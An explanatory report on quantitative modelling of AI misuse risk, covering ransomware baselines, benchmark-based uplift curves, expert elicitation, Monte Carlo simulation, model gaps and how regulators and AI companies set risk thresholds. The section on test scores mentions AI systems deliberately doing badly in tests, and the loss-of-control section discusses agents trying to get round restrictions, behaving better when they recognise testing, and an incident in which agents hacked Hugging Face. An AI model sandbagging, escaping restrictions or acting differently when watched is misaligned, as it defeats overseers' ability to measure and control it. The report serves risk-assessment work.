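*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to cyber attacks and publishes one baseline in full. The baseline covers criminal groups of about ten people who break into companies with 75 to 250 staff, steal their data, encrypt their files and demand a ransom. It assumes that AI gives the attackers no significant help. Its figures come from security companies' surveys, government warnings and police reports, and a cybersecurity specialist reviewed them.

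The groups have to get through nine uncertain stages. The modellers' best estimate for each is between 50% and 90%, so none looks like a serious obstacle, but multiplied together they leave only a 6.4% chance of success. The baseline is then:

10 groups × 200 attacks each × 6.4% × about $0.8 million = about $102 million a year

Recovery accounts for roughly four-fifths of the damage, and the ransom for the rest. The modellers checked whether the figures were plausible for a criminal business. Each group would collect about $2.1 million a year in ransoms, or $210,000 per member before costs. If the estimated 3,000 people in the ransomware trade all earned about that much, ransoms worldwide would come to around $600 million. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, put the actual total for 2024 at $813 million. Equal earnings are a crude assumption, but a tenfold error would have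 shown up.

They also tested whether expert review catches mistakes. Before sending twelve probabilities to one reviewer, they secretly falsified three of them and the reasons given for those three. The reviewer objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single reviewer, and people who see a finished set of figures may still shift their own estimates towards it when the errors are small.

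### Choosing indicators

To estimate how much AI adds to a risk, modellers need a measure that anyone can apply to a new AI system. The most direct evidence comes from uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI. These studies are expensive, and their results apply to one AI system that may be out of date within months. Murray and colleagues therefore rely on benchmarks, standard sets of tasks that developers can run cheaply on every new system. They want benchmarks that researchers trust, that resemble the stages of a real attack, that leading systems have not yet mastered, and whose tasks they can rank by difficulty.

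The cyber models use two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. Both match some stages of an attack well, such as breaking into a web server, and others badly. Neither tests negotiation, for example, so the risk model links success at extorting a ransom to Cybench, because its cryptography tasks might indicate how well the criminals encrypt a victim's files. It is hard to see how a specialist could use those tasks to estimate confidently what share of victims pay.

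### Asking experts for numbers

No statistics connect benchmark scores to crime, so the modellers use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining numerical estimates, with their uncertainty, from specialists. They ask each expert to imagine that criminals have an AI system that can reliably solve benchmark tasks up to a certain difficulty but no harder ones, and to estimate how likely the criminals are to succeed at this stage of the attack. The experts do this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier study, tried this with one benchmark and one factor.

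The result is a curve linking benchmark scores to the chance of success. When a new AI system comes out, modellers can run the benchmark, read the new chance of success off the curve and update the risk estimate without consulting the experts again. This would be very useful to governments if the curve is right.

The procedure follows the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Experts first study the question and answer it on their own. They then meet to compare their figures and reasons, whereas in a traditional Delphi survey they would see only written summaries of each other's answers. After the meeting, each expert gives a second estimate separately, and the organisers combine these mathematically, so the experts don't have to reach a consensus.

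Each answer consists of four numbers. An expert might put the lowest plausible chance of success at 5%, the highest at 20% and the best guess at 10%, and be 80% confident that the true value lies between 5% and 20%. People asked for a 90% range usually make it too narrow, and the protocol's designers try to reduce this error by letting experts state their own confidence.

Building a model this way takes a lot of time. The ransomware model has ten factors to estimate at five levels of difficulty, so each expert gives 50 answers of four numbers each, then repeats them all after the discussion. Murray and colleagues save some effort by leaving out stages that already succeed at least 85% of the time, since AI can't improve them much. Even so, one risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and cyber security, and few people do.

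### A worked example

The figures below are invented. They describe a group of attackers before and after they gain access to a capable AI system.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Multiplier | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 50 | 60 | 1.2 | 12% |
| Attempts per attacker each year | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 27% |
| Chance of success | 5% | 10% | 2 | 46% |
| Damage per success | $4 million | $5 million | 1.25 | 15% |
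| Expected harm per year | $20 million | $90 million | 4.5 | 100% |

Without AI, 100 attempts lead to five successes, which cost $20 million. With AI, 180 attempts lead to 18 successes, which cost $90 million. The 4.5-fold rise is the product of the four multipliers, 1.2 × 1.5 × 2 × 1.25. No factor more than doubles, so a security agency that measured only how much better AI makes each attack would miss more than half of the effect. The last column uses logarithms to divide the rise fairly among the factors, since they multiply each other. The factor of 2 gets 46% of the rise because the logarithm of 2 is 46% of the logarithm of 4.5.

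Each with-AI figure is a guess, so the modellers want to know how much the answer depends on these figures. Monte Carlo simulation replaces each number with a distribution, a range of values with some more likely than others. A computer draws one value at random for each factor, multiplies the values, records the result, and repeats this thousands of times. For quantities such as the number of attackers, Murray and colleagues use a distribution whose mean is (a + 4m + b) / 6, where a is the lowest value, m the most likely and b the highest. For probabilities, they use a related distribution whose values always lie between 0 and 1.

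Suppose the experts keep their best guesses for the world with AI but add ranges, and suppose for simplicity that the same formula applies to all four factors.

| Factor with AI | Lowest | Most likely | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 40 | 60 | 140 | 70 |
| Attempts per attacker each year | 2 | 3 | 10 | 4 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 10% | 30% | 12% |
| Damage per success | $2 million | $5 million | $20 million | $7 million |

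If the factors are independent, the mean of the simulated results is the product of the four means, about $235 million. That is more than two and a half times the $90 million obtained by multiplying the best guesses. The mean is higher because the factors could exceed their best guesses by more than they could fall short of them, and multiplication compounds the difference. Simply multiplying best guesses will therefore tend to underestimate a risk like this one.

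The simulation also shows the spread of results. In principle they could fall anywhere between $3.2 million and $8.4 billion, but either end requires all four factors to be extreme at once, which almost never happens. A minister could use the spread to see, for example, how likely the expected harm is to exceed $500 million a year. The spread reflects how unsure the experts are about an average year, not how much worse a bad year could be.

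In each run, the computer picks one expert and draws every value from that person's estimates, so disagreement among the experts widens the spread of the results. Averaging their figures first could produce a compromise that none of them believes.

### Results for cyber attacks

Murray and colleagues built nine risk models for cyber attacks, ranging from email fraud by amateurs to spying by a leading state, with ransomware and attacks on power companies in between. They invited 43 cyber-security experts to give estimates, and the nine who agreed worked on one model, which covered ransomware attacks on smaller companies. For the other eight models, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced the estimates by playing five invented specialists with different backgrounds. One human expert checked its figures for implausible values.

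The language model also estimated the ransomware case, which allows a direct comparison with the human experts. Their probabilities were close, differing by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. But the language model's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the cost of an attack, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the factors are multiplied, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the language model's.

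Both groups made odd mistakes. The language model sometimes estimated less harm from an AI system that could solve harder tasks, even though that system could also solve all the easier ones. One human expert estimated that AI would cut a factor to a third of its baseline, and another gave the same answer at every level of difficulty. The simulated experts agreed with each other more than the human experts did, but that may only be because one language model simulated all five. Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) focuses on this problem and proposes a more rigorous way to evaluate panels of simulated experts.

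In the models, AI at the level of autumn 2025 increased the expected harm in seven of the nine cases, most of all in email fraud by amateurs. An AI system that could solve every task in both benchmarks would increase it further. Neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently gained more, and none of the four factors was the main cause of the increase across the nine models.

The results are very uncertain. For ransomware against smaller companies, with AI at the 2025 level, 90% of the simulated results fell between about $9 million and $1.7 billion a year, a nearly 200-fold range. That range comes from the simulated experts, who were less uncertain than the human experts.

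In the models of the two remaining cases, state spying and ransomware against large companies, AI reduced the expected harm. This was partly because the simulated experts judged that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But some of the apparent benefit came from how the language model expressed its uncertainty. The baseline ranges had long upper tails, while the language model tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges. As the worked example shows, a shorter upper tail lowers the mean even if the best guess stays the same.

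Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures but think the models are useful for comparing risks and setting priorities. The side effect weakens this claim too, because it lowered some results more than others and could change how the risks rank.

### Newer cyber models

By the middle of 2026, leading AI systems were solving about 93% of Cybench, so the benchmark could no longer distinguish strong systems from stronger ones. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) replaced it with a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The best system of November 2025 in their comparison completed 11 steps on average. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, finished the attack in three of ten attempts at first and in six of ten in a later evaluation. In well under a year, AI systems had nearly reached the skill level that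 the 2025 risk models had treated as hypothetical on one of their two benchmarks. Scores on the new test rise with the computing power that testers allow, so modellers have to fix that amount before they compare systems.

Anterola and colleagues keep the basic multiplication and add a factor for how a company releases its AI system. This factor is 1 when anyone can use the system online, less than 1 when the company vets its customers, and possibly more than 1 when anyone can download the system and remove its safeguards. In the 2025 models, attackers have unrestricted access.

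Their baseline is an outside estimate that cyber attacks cost the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth as much. The choice of baseline matters because uplift multiplies it. Their central figures imply that publicly releasing a system able to complete such an attack would add roughly $67 billion of expected harm a year. Even with the $100 billion baseline, the added harm would exceed $1 billion. Apart from the baseline, most inputs are the team's own illustrative assumptions. The team improved the indicator but did not repeat the slow work of asking experts.

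Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 specialists, compare the six-step method with a rival design that makes fuller use of Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, and each effect has a table of probabilities for every combination of its causes. The six-step method also uses Bayesian networks, but its attack stages form little more than a chain. The rival design adds defences and many interacting conditions, and new evidence about any part of the network updates the rest. This makes it more realistic, but the tables quickly become too large for a panel of experts to fill in. An effect with ten yes-or-no causes needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rows. Specialists haven't agreed on which structure suits which risk, and it is hard to compare results when two teams model the same danger differently.

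### Biological misuse

Murray and colleagues intend their method to work for biological weapons as well, but biology lacks the steady supply of incidents used to set baselines in cyber models. The absence of attacks still puts an upper limit on their likely rate. If a type of attack happened once a decade on average, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing none in 30 years. Thirty years without one is strong evidence that the true rate is lower, but it doesn't show whether the rate is one in a hundred years or one in a hundred thousand.

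Luca Righetti and John Halstead, whose estimates Murray and colleagues describe, start from the possible result of an uplift study instead of a benchmark score. For example, they suppose that AI adds ten percentage points to the share of science students who could make a virus as complex as influenza, and estimate how much this would raise the chance of a lone attacker starting an epidemic. A measured change in what people can do is a better starting point than a test score because it removes one uncertain step from the estimate. But students in a supervised laboratory are a rough guide to attackers, who would also need a motive, equipment and a way to avoid detection.

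When Anterola and colleagues applied the same structure to biology in July 2026, they concluded that the evidence was too thin to support a numerical estimate. They used the model to identify missing measurements, which could at least help a government decide what studies to fund.

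## What current models of AI risk leave out

Anterola and colleagues could not quantify biological misuse because too many measurements were missing. Models that do produce numbers also have gaps, and the people who build them have written much of the published criticism. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists the unsolved problems at each stage of managing the risks of the most capable AI systems. Its 29 authors include Malcolm Murray and Anna Wisakanto, who worked on the methods in the previous section and helped to write the workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues. The lists are therefore well informed, but they deal more with how to improve risk models than with whether governments should use them.

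### Capability scores in place of risk

AI companies mostly decide when to add safeguards by testing what a system can do. According to Ziosi and colleagues, these tests show that harm is possible but often omit outside factors, such as who the attackers are. They also work poorly for some harms, such as violations of people's rights, which a capability test cannot reveal.

*R-BED*, a framework for judging AI systems in use, shows what a test score misses. *R-BED* (2026) builds on a formula from earlier research:

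expected loss = chance of a failure × chance that the failure leads to harm × average severity of the harm

Suppose two hospitals use the same system to read scans, and it makes a serious mistake in one scan out of 1,000. In the first hospital, doctors check the results and one mistake in 100 reaches a patient. In the second, nobody checks and half of the mistakes reach patients. If each mistake that reaches a patient costs £20,000, the expected loss is 20p per scan in the first hospital and £10 in the second, even though the system would get the same test score in both.

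The earlier research assumed that harm requires a failure. *R-BED* adds that harm can come from misuse, or from a system doing what its designers intended. For example, an AI system that writes a convincing fraudulent email for a criminal has not malfunctioned. *R-BED* does not present its framework as a validated way to forecast losses.

Test scores can also be too low. Testers may allow a system less computing power, fewer attempts or worse tools than its users will have, and some systems may deliberately do badly in tests. Murray and colleagues point out that if tests underestimate a system's skills, every risk estimate based on them will be too low. They expect this possibility to outweigh every other uncertainty once modellers include it. Similar results from nine cyber models would offer little reassurance if all of them relied on the same faulty tests.

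Anterola and colleagues have made some progress by including a factor for how a company releases its system, so the same score can lead to different estimates of harm. But they chose the values of that factor themselves. A proper audit would need data on how often identity checks admit the wrong customers, how often users get round safeguards, and how well companies protect the files that contain their models. Some of these figures may not be public.

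### Few pathways, and fewer that reach the harm

Published risk pathways usually cover one area, such as cyber attacks or biological weapons. Touzet and colleagues found that they seldom include every step from the source of danger to the harm.

Models of AI risk often stop short of estimating the harm to victims. For example, a 2025 study by Rodriguez and colleagues, described by Murray and colleagues, picked out typical attacks from more than 12,000 incidents in which attackers used AI. Experts identified the steps that took at least a tenth of an attacker's total resources, and the researchers measured how much AI reduced the cost of those steps. This is useful for deciding which defences to strengthen, but a government would still need to know how many more attacks the savings would cause and how much the victims would lose.

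The models by Murray and colleagues do estimate harm in dollars, but there are only nine, and the team mostly chose familiar kinds of attack. They acknowledge that this could miss new kinds, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars with self-spreading AI software. In December 2025 they thought new kinds of attack were probably a fairly small part of the risk over the following 12 months. Seven months later, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. One incident does not prove the estimate wrong, but the nine models leave out attackers of that type.

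A model that covers only part of the risk gives a lower bound on the total. Suppose a government decides to tolerate up to $3 billion a year in extra cyber losses, and the pathways it has modelled add up to $2 billion. It can't conclude that the risk is acceptable, because the missing pathways could cost more than another $1 billion. If the modelled pathways added up to $4 billion, it would know that the limit had been passed, provided the estimates were right. Jackson and colleagues therefore think partial models are better for comparing defences than for showing that a system is safe.

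Modellers have no agreed test for when a set of pathways is large enough. In cyber, they can check their pathways against MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods, to see what they have left out. There is no equivalent for biological or chemical weapons, harmful manipulation, or loss of control. Wisakanto and colleagues' method covers many more hazards, but rates their likelihood and severity only in broad bands. For now, modellers have to choose between covering many risks roughly and a few in detail.

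### Steps that are not independent

Suppose an attack has three stages and 40% of criminal groups can get through each one. If groups that pass one stage are no more likely than others to pass the next, the share that completes the attack is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%. But if the same skilled groups pass all three stages, the share is 40%, more than six times as high.

Modellers can still multiply in the second case if they use conditional probabilities. Among groups that have already passed the first stage, the chance of passing the second is 100%, not 40%. Murray and colleagues ask their experts for this kind of probability. These are hard to estimate well, because the expert has to imagine attackers skilled enough to have passed the earlier stages, while statistics about a single stage usually cover everyone who tried it.

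AI creates another link between the stages. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current models treat their factors as independent, which is rarely justified. An AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Suppose modellers think it equally likely that attackers using a new system will have a 70% chance of success at every stage or a 10% chance at every stage.

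| How the simulation treats the three stages | Average chance of completing the attack |
|---|---|
| Draws each stage separately | 6.4% |
| Draws all three together | 17.2% |

If each of three stages independently has a 40% chance of occurring, the chance of all three is 6.4%. Now suppose the stages are linked, so that each has a 70% chance in one scenario and a 10% chance in another, equally likely one. The average chance at each stage is still 40%, but the chance of all three rises to 17.2%, the average of 34.3% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) and 0.1% (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). A modeller who ignored the link would underestimate the risk by almost two-thirds.

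The simulation by Murray and colleagues captures part of the dependence between its inputs, because each run takes all its values from one expert, and an expert who thinks AI is very useful at one stage is likely to think so at the others. But Murray and colleagues did not estimate the link between the number of attackers and their chance of success, although better odds would probably attract more criminals.

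Assuming independence can also make a risk look too high. If attackers have three independent ways into a network, each with a 40% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 78.4%. If all three depend on the same careless administrator, that chance could be as low as 40%. A model that contains both kinds of structure could be wrong in either direction.

Later attempts also depend on earlier ones. Touzet and colleagues give the example of phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to obtain passwords. Attackers who fail 100 times learn something from those failures, so giving every attempt the same odds underestimates the chance that they eventually get in.

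Modellers have well-known mathematical methods for handling such links. They can add a shared cause, such as the attacker's skill, that affects several stages, or use a copula, a function that ties several uncertain quantities together without changing the distribution of each one. Murray and colleagues describe both methods but left them out of their cyber models for simplicity. Anterola and colleagues say that a mature model should map the dependencies and weight each outcome by its joint probability, and they list their own model's handling of dependencies as a limitation.

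Links between factors are hard to model because there is little data on them. The ransomware model has ten factors, which makes 45 pairs that might be linked. Jackson and colleagues warn that guessing at these links could add more uncertainty than it removes. Until better data exists, modellers could run each model twice, once with independent stages and once with closely linked ones, and publish both results. For the three-stage attack, the results would be 6.4% and 40%, a gap wide enough to show a minister that neither figure should be relied on.

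### Laboratory results and harm in the world

Models of catastrophic AI risk are hard to check against past events. The catastrophes have not happened, and few people have documented the near misses, whereas insurers can check a model of flood risk against records of past floods.

Records of smaller incidents are sparse and uneven. Many public databases of AI incidents depend on voluntary reports. Ziosi and colleagues warn that these databases may therefore reflect which incidents attracted attention more than which are likely or severe. Cybersecurity has better records than most fields, but Jackson and colleagues note that the usual lists of software flaws don't record whether AI was involved, and that estimates of damage vary widely between sources.

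An attack from February 2026 shows why it is hard to learn from incidents. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, describes an unskilled attacker who used several commercial AI services to break into devices. The attacker reportedly used passwords stolen in earlier incidents, and the devices had weak passwords and no second check on who was logging in. The account doesn't show how many of the devices the attacker could have broken into without AI. GAO also found that there are no widely accepted criteria for assessing how good generative AI is at cyberattack or cyberdefence, and several experts it consulted named insufficient data sharing as a key problem.

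Tests are more controlled than incidents but less realistic. Most involve one AI system working alone, whereas a real attack involves people, defenders and often several systems. Studies with a representative number of human participants are uncommon because they are slow and expensive. They will soon matter more, because criminals are adopting AI in ways that outsiders can't see. Once most attacks involve some AI, there will be few without it for comparison, and experiments with recruited volunteers may be the only way left to measure how much AI helps attackers.

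Murray and colleagues want to make predictions that could be proven wrong, so they plan to publish estimates of uplift studies' results before the studies take place. They also suggest checking their models against security companies' records. One model predicts that some ransomware groups will each carry out substantially more attacks once AI can solve every task in the BountyBench benchmark, and the increase should be large enough for these companies to notice. If a model predicted a tenfold increase in damage and losses stayed flat, that would be strong evidence against the model.

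A successful prediction would be harder to interpret, because a rise in ransomware could have several causes. AI systems and criminal methods are changing at the same time, and criminals can also use freely downloadable systems. Still, this is the most promising work on the problem, although it is only possible for harms that happen often enough to produce annual figures, which rules out engineered pandemics.

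Other checks test whether a model is consistent. Murray and colleagues asked their language model to estimate uplift from two similar benchmarks, and its answers differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points. However, consistent estimates can still be inaccurate. In related work, the language model's estimates closely matched those of one group of human experts but not those of another, so it is unclear which group it should match. Jackson and colleagues add that using AI to estimate the risks of AI is circular, and that more capable systems might come to bias the results.

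### Loss of control

The method that Murray and colleagues use multiplies the risk without AI by the uplift from AI. Without AI, nobody could lose control of it, so for this risk the baseline is zero and the result is zero whatever the uplift. Murray and colleagues accept that this step works differently for loss of control, but believe the rest of the method would apply, because there is still an actor, a series of steps and a measurable harm. They have not tested this.

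Modellers would have to estimate the risk directly. Suppose companies give AI agents 10 million long tasks a year. In one task in a million, an agent tries to get round its restrictions, and one attempt in 100 succeeds. That makes ten attempts a year and, on average, one success every ten years. These figures are invented, but a real estimate would need the number of tasks, the rate of attempts and the rate of success.

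Modellers would estimate the rate of escape attempts mostly from tests, but AI systems can sometimes recognise that they are being tested. If they behave better when they do, the true rate is higher than the measured one. Even with an accurate rate, modellers would need to know how much damage an escape does to estimate the risk, and that could be anything from an afternoon of repairs to the permanent loss of important systems. Ziosi and colleagues name the lack of relevant historical data as the obstacle to measuring this risk.

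Specialists also disagree about whether people would lose control of AI suddenly or gradually. The two would need different models, and only a sudden escape resembles an attack. A method for mapping catastrophic AI risks, published in 2025, covers loss of control, but it describes causes in words and does not estimate probabilities.

The Hugging Face incident gives modellers a real sequence of early steps to work from. If Britain sets up the near-miss reporting that it was considering in the autumn, modellers could begin to estimate how often agents complete each of these steps. But there is still no evidence about how often such incidents would grow into something much worse.

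### Harms with no attacker and no single event

Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method works for labour-market disruption or bias. Jackson and colleagues leave both out of their study, although they think some of the same questions may apply.

The formula leaves out job losses because it starts with a number of attackers, and a company that replaces its call-centre staff with AI is not an attacker. Serious harm would come from thousands of companies doing this at about the same time, and its size would depend on whether new jobs appeared and how the government responded. Two of the British AI scenarios for 2030, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, have the same level of AI capability but very different effects on jobs. A curve that linked test scores to job losses would have to give the same estimate for both.

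Concentration of power fits the formula even less well. A company could become dominant through a series of legal steps, many of which would benefit its customers, such as building a larger data centre or selling a more popular product. The harm also has no agreed unit. Measuring it in dollars would be misleading, because a country could grow richer while a few people gained control over most of its important decisions.

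Some researchers have proposed ways to model and set limits on discrimination and socioeconomic harm, but Ziosi and colleagues also cite work arguing that large conceptual problems remain. *R-BED* lets users measure severity in units other than money, such as hours of disruption or people affected, which helps with harms that have no natural price. But its formula still starts from a single exposure that can go wrong, and gradual changes have no such starting point.

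Leaving out these harms could distort priorities. If officials saw a table with $100 million a year for ransomware and a blank for job losses, many would read the blank as a small number. Economists' labour-market models and scenarios suit risks such as job losses better than an extended attack formula would. Officials could present the results beside the risk estimates without adding them together.

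### Estimates that go out of date

Most AI risk models describe a likely attack against the defences in place at a particular time. The curves that Murray and colleagues built from experts' answers are meant to stay valid for longer, but those experts had certain defences in mind. The same score will correspond to less harm if companies later use AI to find and repair their software flaws, and to more harm if criminals find better ways to use the same system.

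Anterola and colleagues set the help that AI gives defenders to zero, so their estimate of harm doesn't subtract any benefit. GAO reports that defenders already use generative AI to find flaws in source code and to search large amounts of network data, so the true figure is probably above zero. But without accepted criteria for measuring defensive skill, any other figure would also be a guess.

Modellers could represent how attackers and defenders respond to each other over time, but that adds many more quantities to estimate. Alternatively, they could keep the models simple and redo them often, but participants at Jackson and colleagues' workshop doubted that risk modellers and testers had the resources to keep up.

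The workshop leaned towards using several simple models instead of one elaborate one, as weather forecasters do. Two models might produce very different estimates of annual damage but both show that protecting backups would reduce it more than training staff would. A security agency could act on that shared result even if it trusted neither estimate, but it would still need to check that the models did not share a faulty input.

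Comparing each new AI system only with the one before it can hide a gradual rise in risk. Companies use several baselines, including their own previous system and their competitors' systems. Suppose a company accepts any release that adds no more than 20% to the risk of its last one. After ten releases, the risk could be more than six times as high, even though every release met the company's limit. Ziosi and colleagues describe this as a "boiling frog" dynamic. A fixed baseline from before AI would reveal the increase, but it becomes harder to estimate every year as attacks without AI disappear.

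### Seventeen assessments with no level of risk

Government assessments have had a more basic gap. In October 2023, President Biden ordered the federal agencies responsible for critical infrastructure, such as water, energy and banking, to assess the risks of AI in their sectors within 90 days and every year afterwards. Nine agencies produced 17 assessments. *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (GAO, 2024) checked them against six basic activities.

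| Activity | Assessments that did it fully | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 | 2 in part |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 | None |
| Identify possible risks, including their likelihood | 0 | 16 in part, 1 not at all |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 | 17 fell short |
| Identify ways to reduce risks | 16 | 1 not at all |
| Match those ways to particular risks | 0 | 7 in part, 10 not at all |

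None of the 17 assessments measured both how likely a harm was and how large it would be, and only one identified likelihood. The agencies listed many remedies, such as backup systems and switches to turn off a compromised AI system, but could not say which were most urgent. One assessment mentioned several strategies for keeping networks reliable but did not identify them. GAO did not name the agencies or sectors because the information could be sensitive.

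The agencies blamed the 90-day deadline, the pace of change in AI and the lack of data. These are fair points, and a rushed estimate of likelihood might have been little better than a guess. But most agencies had also followed a Department of Homeland Security template that did not ask for likelihood or an overall level of risk. Unlike most of the gaps in the research models, this one was partly caused by a badly designed form.

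The department improved the template in August 2024 and invited agencies to use percentages or rankings, but GAO found that it still did not fully cover likelihood or the level of risk. The department agreed to fix this and expected to finish by 31 March 2025. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's order, ending its requirement for annual assessments. In March he ordered a review of infrastructure policy, and the department says it can't develop new assessments for the sectors until the review is complete.

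GAO still lists its recommendation as open. According to its latest update, from July 2026, the department expects to finish by 31 March 2027, two years later than planned. Even if it meets that date, the agencies will be starting again more than three years after their first attempt, which they made when AI agents could do very little on their own.

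## Who models AI risk and who decides what is tolerable

Even if the American agencies had scored every risk correctly, someone would still have had to decide which scores were too high. That decision requires a risk threshold, a stated level of risk above which an activity must stop or change.

Governing a dangerous technology involves building a risk model, checking it, setting a threshold and acting on the result. Building and checking the model take technical skill, but the checker also needs some independence from the builder. Setting a threshold means deciding how much danger people should accept in return for a benefit, and engineers have no special right to decide that for everyone else. Acting on the result takes legal power, or at least a willingness to delay a profitable product.

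### Aviation and nuclear power

American and European regulators require any failure that would destroy an airliner to occur less than about once per billion flight hours. They derived the figure from accident records. Serious accidents were happening about once per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused roughly a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. Regulators did not want new aircraft to do worse. They assumed that an airliner might have about 100 ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share of the total, which comes to one per billion hours.

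No manufacturer can fly an aircraft for a billion hours to prove that it meets the limit, so its engineers calculate the probability with methods such as fault trees, and the regulator reviews their work. Touzet and colleagues point out that regulators also impose some rules regardless of probability. For example, an airliner must be able to climb even if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off.

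The Boeing 737 MAX shows how this arrangement can fail even when the threshold is sound. The strictest limit applies only to failures that the manufacturer classes as catastrophic. MCAS was software that pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing classed its unwanted activation two levels below catastrophic because it assumed pilots would correct the problem within seconds. The lower classification let Boeing rely on a single sensor. The American regulator had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people.

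In American nuclear power, the company that runs a reactor builds the risk model, because it knows the plant best. Engineers from other companies review the model against an industry standard. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then reviews how the company uses the model, and keeps simpler models of its own for comparison. It also stations inspectors at the plants and can order a reactor to shut down.

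The NRC's commissioners set the threshold in 1986, after several years of public consultation. They decided that a neighbour's risk of sudden death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. An American's chance of dying in an accident was about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the goal is no more than 5 in 10 million. Deaths are hard to calculate, so regulators mostly use a simpler goal, that serious damage to the reactor core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation. These are goals, not legal limits. Operators must also show that every plant can withstand a fixed list of severe accidents, whatever their probability.

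Britain set its figures after a public inquiry into a reactor at Sizewell. The inspector recommended that the safety regulator publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable, so that people could argue about them. The resulting guidance set the highest tolerable risk of death from a large industrial plant at 1 in 10,000 a year for any member of the public and 1 in 1,000 a year for the plant's workers.

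### Thresholds that AI companies set for themselves

AI companies' own thresholds are mostly levels of capability that trigger extra safeguards. OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached "Critical", its top level, for cyber-security, in an assessment that the blogger thezvi reviewed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. It released the system with stronger protections. This may have been the right decision, but OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the assessment and decided how to respond.

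Companies can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's policy lets its chief executive, its board and others veto big advances, but thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company can rewrite the policy at any time. The third version dropped an earlier pledge to slow down or stop on its own if Anthropic could not show that the risks were under control. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Forkast reports that an expert panel found industry leaders more broadly weakening or abandoning earlier commitments to pause.

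The arithmetic used in aviation suggests another reason why a company can't set this kind of threshold alone. Suppose a government decided that AI should cause a disaster with 1,000 deaths no more than once in 10,000 years. With five leading developers and ten risk pathways at each, an equal split would allow each pathway at each company to cause one such disaster in 500,000 years. A regulator could work out each company's share, but a company can't do so without knowing how many rivals it has and how much of the total they are using. No existing risk model could confirm that a company had met such a limit, since even the estimate for ransomware attacks on smaller companies covered a nearly 200-fold range.

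### The European Union

The European Union has gone furthest in dividing these two jobs by law. Its AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose systems to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, those that could do large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a system belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to comply. It calls on signatories to model systemic risks and names four that they must always consider: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

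Each company that signs gives the AI Office, part of the European Commission, two main documents: a framework explaining how it will judge and manage risk, and a report on each new system with its risk modelling, test results and the company's reasons for releasing it. Signatories must normally bring in outside evaluators too, but can go without if they search and find nobody qualified. They must report serious incidents within deadlines that start at two days for major disruption to critical infrastructure. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show the AI Office how they do so.

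Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained its enforcement powers over these companies in August 2026. It can demand documents, test a system or appoint experts to test it, and tell a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a system. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The code mostly lets companies decide how much risk is tolerable. Each one defines its own risk tiers and explains why the risk remaining after its safeguards is acceptable. The AI Office can disagree, but it has published no figure of its own, so it would have to argue each case separately against a company that knows its system much better. Two companies could also release equally dangerous systems under different definitions of acceptable risk.

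### Britain

The AI Security Institute, which the British government set up in 2023 inside the science department, is one of the strongest public testers of advanced AI. In March 2026 Narayan told parliament that it focuses on risks with serious security implications, including cyber misuse, chemical and biological risks, and what AI systems can do autonomously. The institute does the second job and some of the first, and it briefs ministers.

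The institute has no statutory powers, so it tests companies' systems only by agreement and cannot demand access to a system, delay a release or make a company report an incident. This has worked reasonably well while the companies wanted its expertise, but a company that expected a bad result could refuse. The science department scores AI risks in a register that it does not publish, so nobody outside government knows whether Britain has a threshold for AI risk.

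### The United States

The American equivalent is smaller and less stable. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is a Commerce Department unit that evaluates advanced AI systems. *Super intelligence* is President Trump's preferred term for AI. Independent en Español's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, a translated Associated Press story, puts CAISSI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The government hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed them within days, and the replacement resigned a few months later. In August, Congress began asking why CAISSI had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems.

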